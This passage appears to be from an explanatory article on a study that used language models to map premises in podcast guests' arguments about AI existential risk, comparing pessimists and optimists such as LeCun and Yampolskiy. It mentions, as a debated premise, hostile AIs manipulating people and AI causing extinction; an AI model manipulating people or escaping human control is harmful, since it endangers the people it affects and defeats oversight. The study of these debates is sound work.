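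The podcast's guests reached 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 of them pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When Koçak and colleagues paired opposing conclusions from different speakers, 82% of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37% of pairs on employment and 26% on human relationships. The guests differed mainly over forecasts and causes, much less over values or present facts. For example, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy agreed that extinction would be unacceptable, and agreed about the current state of the technology. They disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

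Several of LeCun's premises are about limits on an AI system's reach. He expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, and personal AI assistants to block manipulation by hostile AIs much as spam filters block junk mail. Evidence could support or undermine both claims, and experiments on persuasion have begun to provide some.

Pessimistic conclusions across the whole podcast relied on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, an average of 5.85 against 5.47. That alone doesn't make them less likely to be true, because how the premises combine matters more than how many there are. Suppose an argument has six independent premises, each with a 90% chance of being right. If the argument needs all six, the chance that they are all right is 53%. If any one of three separate pairs is enough, the chance that at least one pair is right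 is over 99%. The same applies to Carlsmith's steps and the routes they leave out.

The language models had to infer about a third of the causal claims because speakers never stated them. This partly supports the sceptics' complaint that people who argue AI could cause extinction assume its reach without showing it, though optimists left premises unstated too. The models may have added premises that some speakers would reject, and guests on one podcast aren't a representative sample of experts.
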